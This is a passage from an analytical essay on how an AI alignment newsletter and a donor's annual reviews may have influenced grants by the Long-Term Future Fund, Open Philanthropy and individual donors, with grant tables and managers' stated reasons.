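The fund also paid for other explanatory work, giving Robert Miles $60,000 in September 2020, mainly for videos about AI safety. In the EA Forum comments on the Long-Term Future Fund report, a reader complained that Miles had put only four videos on his own channel in a year. An EA Funds employee replied that he had also made three for another channel and published the newsletter's podcast. The reader doubted that reading Shah's text aloud for the podcast took much effort.

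The following spring, the fund gave $60,000 to Adam Shimi, an independent researcher. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave, the manager who recommended the grant, praised Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness. Gleave thought that universities and company laboratories gave people too little reason to write such reviews, though he wasn't sure that a field this small needed many of them. These managers plainly valued summaries, which is different from adopting the conclusions of the person who wrote them.

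### From the newsletter to the fund

The September 2020 report also announced two new managers, Gleave and Asya Bergal. The Long-Term Future Fund cited the summaries and opinions Bergal wrote for the newsletter as evidence that she understood AI at a technical level. It also cited her research at AI Impacts, her work on forecasting computer hardware and her earlier research at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. She had strong references and had served a trial round in July. By the following spring she was chairing the fund and working for Open Philanthropy.

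The newsletter did affect who controlled money, though probably only modestly, since Bergal had other ways to show her ability. This is much weaker evidence that it affected where the money went. The grants she wrote up over the next two rounds included $44,668 for research on monitoring what happens inside an AI system, $71,500 for an online course on the economics of advanced AI, and $5,280 for Filan's podcast. She justified the podcast grant by citing 200 to 400 downloads per episode and anecdotes from people who had found the podcast useful.

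One of her first grants bears more directly on whether published opinions influence a field. She recommended $5,000 for Alexis Carlier, mostly for a survey of why leading researchers worked on AI risk. Bergal thought these researchers' opinions strongly affected "the views and research directions of other effective altruists", but that only a small and perhaps unrepresentative set of them had been written down. Shah had been publishing his opinions for more than two years by then, so many of those were presumably his. Bergal did not name him or the newsletter, though she knew the newsletter from the inside.

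Gleave's link to the digests is weaker. Shah thanked him in the 2018-19 review, but both were doctoral students at CHAI and would have talked about alignment anyway. Gleave also stayed out of the decision on CHAI's grant because he was a student there.

In late 2020 the fund agreed to pay Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a doctorate at Cambridge on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of advanced AI. Ngo had been one of the newsletter's first outside contributors. Bergal wrote up the grant in the fund's November report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). She based her case on his philosophical writing, especially a long report on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and did not mention the newsletter.

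In the passage Bergal quoted from his application, Ngo wrote that early arguments for AI risk had applied ideas like utility maximisation where they did not belong, and he credited this criticism to Shah, the researcher Eric Drexler and himself. Bergal agreed with Ngo's justification for the project, so one of Shah's arguments became part of the reasoning behind a grant. But the argument came from Shah's own essays, Drexler and Ngo had also made it, and the grant was not for work on intent alignment or oversight.

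Shah also advised the fund directly. In the same round, it gave up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who did not want a public report. The managers had all voted for the grant, but they worried that donors could not check it, so they asked Shah for an outside review. He found the grant clearly worth funding, and his main concern was that the student might leave safety research after graduating. The newsletter had probably helped donors trust Shah's judgment, but other researchers could also fill this role. In the next round, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI reviewed another anonymous grant, which provided $33,000 partly for work on learning from human preferences.

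The fund gave CHAI a further $48,000 in 2021 for research engineers. Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager, put Shah first in a list of good alignment researchers CHAI had produced, but didn't mention the newsletter.

### What the fund paid for

Gleave's stated reasons for one of the fund's oversight grants did not involve the digests. Joe Collman received $25,000 in September 2020 to work on debate, after receiving $10,000 the previous November (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Gleave explained that the managers had heard good things about Collman's work and that Collman had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes, who was testing debate on human participants at OpenAI. Collman planned to help with those tests and to build simplified settings in which AI systems could learn to debate. Gleave usually set a high bar for people working alone, but thought Collman had shown he could make progress.

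The fund's other oversight grants went to Ought. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Matt Wage justified a $50,000 grant by saying that Ought had an interesting approach and a strong team. Ought also got nearly all its money from two sources and wanted to add others. In the same round, MIRI received $50,000, and $30,000 each went to three independent researchers whose work MIRI staff would assess.

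The table compares the fund's oversight grants with those for MIRI and for independent researchers doing similar theoretical work. It covers eight rounds, and the grants are only roughly sorted. The first row comes from the EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018), a joint explanation for two funds that Nick Beckstead then managed. The second comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), which covers a small round of $95,500.

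| Round | Oversight | MIRI and similar theory |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $0 | $488,994 |
| November 2018 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| April 2019 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| August 2019 | $0 | $50,000 |
| November 2019 | $10,000 | At least $30,000 |
| September 2020 | $25,000 | $0 |
| November 2020 | $0 | $100,000 |
| May 2021 | $0 | $35,000 |

Even without the large grant of August 2018, theory received about four times as much as oversight. But these totals aren't a good measure of enthusiasm. Wage kept the grants to Ought small because Ought was shorter of staff than of money, and Habryka gave MIRI only $50,000 in April 2019 because its finances were sound. The managers could also choose only from those who applied, and most oversight researchers worked at OpenAI or DeepMind and didn't need a $30,000 grant. A real turn towards oversight could therefore have had little effect on these totals.

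The managers' stated reasons are more informative than the totals. Their April and August 2019 reports don't mention the newsletter or Larks, and neither do the reasons they gave for technical alignment grants in November 2020 and May 2021. A manager could have first read about debate in the newsletter and forgotten that by the time an application arrived. But Habryka was trying to explain the real thinking behind his decisions, including reasons he expected to sound odd. In August 2019 he wrote that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, was very likely the most important thing drawing productive researchers into alignment. He would probably have mentioned the newsletter too if it had strongly influenced his decisions.

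The managers repeatedly cited the opinions of people they trusted. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 in April 2019 for work that included limiting an AI's side effects. Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to solve the main problems, and said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about it. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for a man with whom he had founded a software company, partly because Zhu learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Zhu disclosed the connection, but Larks had objected to this kind of funding.

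In August 2019 Habryka worried about information cascades in work on biological risks, where beliefs could spread without evidence because secrecy kept people from sharing their reasons. Alignment researchers mostly argued in public, so he could check their reasoning, but he often didn't have time.

In November 2020 the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for her mathematical theory of learning agents, which Larks's reviews had left out. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in that round. He admitted that he didn't fully understand her agenda, and he relied on strong references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and some independent researchers. He also praised her reviews of posts from 2018, which probably included her criticism of Christiano's definition.

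### The larger money

The fund's grants were small beside those of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was then the largest funder of work on AI risk. These were its main grants to four of the organisations in the argument:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
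| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 |
| 2019 | MIRI | More than $2 million over two years |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1 million |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1.6 million |
| April 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

Open Philanthropy had committed about $40 million of this, three-quarters of the total, before Shah sent out the newsletter's first public issue. The grant to Ought came in May 2018, a month after that issue, which is very little time for a newsletter to change a funder's mind and for the funder to investigate and pay an organisation.

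The OpenAI grant makes up most of the total. It was general support rather than payment for a research programme, and it gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. But it shows how the case for intent alignment could have reached the largest funder without any digest. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were among its own technical advisers, so its staff could ask Christiano what he meant by alignment.

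The timing of the later grants cannot show whether Shah influenced them, because by 2019 Open Philanthropy's staff could have been reading his newsletter every week. But the later grants did not follow the turn toward intent alignment very closely. Ought received $2.6 million in the winter of 2019–20, and a few months later MIRI received almost three times as much. If Shah's coverage made Open Philanthropy less inclined to fund agent foundations, other considerations outweighed it.

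MIRI is also a fair test of Larks's influence on large funders. He declined to donate to it in 2018 and 2019, partly because of its secrecy, and Open Philanthropy then made its largest grant to MIRI up to that point. Open Philanthropy first funded Ought in May 2018, while Larks was still undecided that December. Its $1 million grant to Ought came shortly before he chose Ought in 2019. Its $1.6 million grant came soon after, but Open Philanthropy would probably have started investigating a grant of that size before he made his choice.

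Christiano offered money himself in a public call for alignment proposals. He defined alignment more broadly there than in his essay, so applicants did not have to accept his way of dividing up the problem. Since even Christiano, who proposed the narrow definition, did not always insist on it as a funder, counting grants for "alignment" cannot show how many funders had adopted it.

### Donors who read Larks

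Larks wrote for individual donors, who seldom publish their reasons for giving. He compared his work to GiveWell's. Each year, GiveWell estimates how much money it has directed to its recommended charities, using the donations that pass through it and reports from the charities. Larks published no similar estimate and would have found it hard to make one, since he did not handle donations.

The organisations Larks covered were also harder to judge than GiveWell's. Habryka explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund report of August 2019, when discussing the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes bednets, so an evaluator can use trials of bednets to predict fairly well what the next donation will do. Habryka then imagined a version of the charity whose staff did whatever they thought best, such as medical research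 or political campaigning. To assess it, GiveWell would have to judge the staff's thinking and the organisation's culture. Alignment groups resemble this imagined charity, so donors could learn much less from Larks's figures than from GiveWell's.

Larks is the only donor whose choices can be traced to the review with any confidence. Other donors who said they followed his advice are hard to find. GCRI received its $250,000 donation at around the time Larks was praising its output. His figures could have persuaded a donor to give, but there is no evidence that this one had read them.

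He may have influenced others who never mentioned it, and a few readers would have been enough to make a difference to a small organisation. If 100 people had each given $1,000 on his advice, the money would have covered about 1.5% of the $6.8 million that MIRI planned to spend in 2020, or 40% of the $250,000 that GCRI spent in 2019.

Some of his readers may have followed him to the Long-Term Future Fund, which he chose in December 2019. The fund had already attracted money while he was sceptical of it, including an unexpected donation of about $715,000 in early 2019. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. It isn't clear how many of its donors followed alignment research. When EA Funds surveyed them in 2020, some were surprised at how many grants concerned AI risk, and others would have preferred grants to established institutions.

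Anyone who gave to the fund because Larks had chosen it was also letting its managers decide where the money went next. The managers read applications, talked to applicants and asked researchers they trusted, whereas Larks had worked from papers and budgets. Much of what they learned was the kind of private information he had tried to do without.
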